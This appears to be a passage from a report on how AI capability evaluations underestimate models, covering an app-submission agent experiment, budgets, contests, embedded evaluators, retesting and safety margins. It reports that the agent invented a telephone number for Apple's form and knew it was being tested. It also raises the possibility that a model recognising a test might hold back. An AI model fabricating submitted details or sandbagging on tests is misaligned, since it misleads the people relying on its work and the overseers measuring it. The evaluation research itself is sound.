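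The researchers kept the programming simple in their iPhone app experiment because they were interested in the certificates, forms, privacy policy and review process that Apple's store requires. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with control of nearly everything on a virtual Mac. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50, and the researchers did two dry runs that stopped before submission.

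The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but four of those were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' requirement that they approve the release, or a harness crash. The avoidable one happened when the agent lost track of login details it already had.

The wait for Apple's decision accounted for most of the cost, partly because the researchers had set the harness to wake the agent every five minutes instead of the default 30. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed the checks to simpler helper agents and began keeping shorter notes. The cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

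The records also showed that the agent had made up a telephone number for Apple's form, which the result alone would not have revealed. The researchers had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. Apple accepted the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing and a screenshot was badly formatted.

The agent also knew it was being evaluated. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this matters little for a test of ability, because an agent that succeeds has shown it can do the task. The argument does not cover failures, since an agent that recognises a test might hold back.

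They list many other limits. Other researchers may be unable to reproduce such a test, and a few runs cannot reliably rank models. Judging the results takes experts a lot of time, and even careful readers can miss something in records that may run to hundreds of millions of tokens. When people help the agent, it is hard to tell how much it did itself. The internet also changes, so an agent that repeats the task next year may find the answer online.

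The experiment left OpenClaw mostly at its default settings so that the result would resemble what an ordinary user could expect. Default settings are less suited to finding the best an agent can do. This did not matter here because the agent succeeded, but a failure would not have shown whether an agent with a better harness could succeed. Results from one team and one agent also cannot show what a crowd would do.

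Kapoor and colleagues' survey of earlier experiments includes one in which the software company Cursor had a large group of agents write a web browser. At first the agents had no hierarchy, and the group was only as effective as two or three agents. After Cursor reorganised the group, it produced a working browser engine, though far from professional quality. An evaluator who had tried only the original arrangement would have concluded that large groups were useless.

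Reporting results at several budgets is a cheaper remedy, and mainly helps account for outsiders' larger budgets. Suppose a model solves none of ten tasks at $10 per task, one at $100 and four at $1,000. A report that gives only the middle result puts the model at 10%. Readers who see all three results can tell that somebody with more money would probably get further. If the model had instead solved four tasks at every budget, its final score would be the same, but there would be much less reason to expect extra spending to help. The highest budget accounts for most of the cost, $10,000 of the $11,100 in this example.

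### Bringing in outsiders

Prizes can attract people with different skills and harnesses before a model is released. Palisade's contests show that this need not be expensive, although they drew few outside AI teams. Contests do not easily reproduce cooperation, because competing teams keep their methods to themselves.

The designers of the *Portal 2* game had a partial answer. Valve gave every game it had made to anyone who earned all 36 puzzle rewards. The developers also picked out people who had helped others, for instance by running the players' wiki, and flew the adults among them to the launch party. Some of the most useful organisers among the players had earned no rewards and did not own the games.

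Valve then accidentally showed how much these people mattered when, shortly before the finale, it invited them to its offices and encouraged them to withdraw from the game so that they could pretend to have been kidnapped. Nobody kept the wiki up to date, and other players lost track of what was happening. To encourage similar help among AI teams, a prize could reward a method that other teams build on, as well as the highest score. The main risk of such a contest is that it gives strangers access to a model before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

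AI companies have recently tried giving a few outside evaluators longer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff members would have much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic may insist on narrow redactions to their reports but may not block the reports. OpenAI described a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These groups work within agreed limits and publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

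Embedded evaluators can see whether a company's own testers used good tools and gave the model enough attempts, which is hard for an outsider to judge from a finished report. They improve an isolated test, but they are still a small number of specialists and do not bring in thousands of people with unpredictable skills.

### Repeating the tests

An evaluator cannot test a model with a tool that nobody has invented yet. The search for Satoshi failed for 14 years, then ended within days of somebody trying a new face-recognition service. The Frontier Model Forum advises treating test results as valid for a limited time, which directly addresses this cause of underestimation.

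Retesting gets more expensive as models accumulate. A company that releases six models a year and keeps each available for two years has 12 to retest. Testing each one every three months at $20,000 a test would cost $960,000 a year. The $20,000 is about what the first round of FrontierMath Erdős cost for five models together. The company could save money by repeating only the tasks that a model had come close to solving, but it could then miss cases where a new tool lets a model solve a task it had been nowhere near solving.

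The company also has to decide when to retest. Testing on a fixed date catches gradual improvements that nobody announces, and a major new harness is a reason to test sooner. If the weights are already published, a bad result comes too late to stop the release, but the company can still warn the people who will have to deal with the consequences. For example, Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their app four weeks before they announced it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit apps in large numbers.

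### How wide a margin

A safety margin like those in OpenAI's governance framework is easy to write into a policy and can allow for any cause of underestimation, including cooperation among users. But the evidence for choosing its size is poor, because it consists mostly of published cases of large underestimates.

One objection is that a margin wide enough to be safe would flag almost every model. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if users can get it to score 60% on some test. The table shows which models the company would flag if it set its margin to match a gap people have found in the past.

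| Past gap | Size in percentage points | Flags models scoring above |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 4 | 56% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23 | 37% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 24 | 36% |
| PutnamBench | 34.5 | 25.5% |
| InterCode-CTF | 52 | 8% |
| CyberSecEval 2, larger gap | 95 | Every model |

With the widest margin, the company would flag even a model that failed every task, so it would have no reason to run the test.

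One reply is that a flag can lead to a more expensive test instead of stopping the release, as a positive medical screening leads to a second examination. Another is that careful evaluators do not need the widest margins. Much of the Cyber Apocalypse gap arose because Palisade's harness could not connect to other machines, and an evaluator who has tried several current harnesses is unlikely to miss something so basic. A company that spends more on elicitation could then justify a narrower margin. This rewards good testing but also tempts companies to exaggerate how well they tested, so someone independent should check.

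A needless precaution may also cost much less than a missed danger. If precautions cost *C* and would prevent a harm that costs *H*, they are worth taking when the probability *p* of that harm satisfies

*p* > *C*/*H*

If the harm would be 50 times as great as the burden of the precautions, the precautions are worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 2%. If they would work only half the time, the threshold is 4%. It can therefore be right to flag most leading models, and to add safeguards when tests are inconclusive, as several companies did in 2025.

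These replies do not fully answer the objection. Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, such as biologists, and staff may stop taking a warning seriously if every model triggers it. But a company can use different margins for different decisions. If the danger line is 60%, it might monitor a hosted model more closely once it scores 8% and pay for an outside test once it scores 36%. It might refuse to publish the weights of any model that scores above 8%, because published weights can never be recalled.
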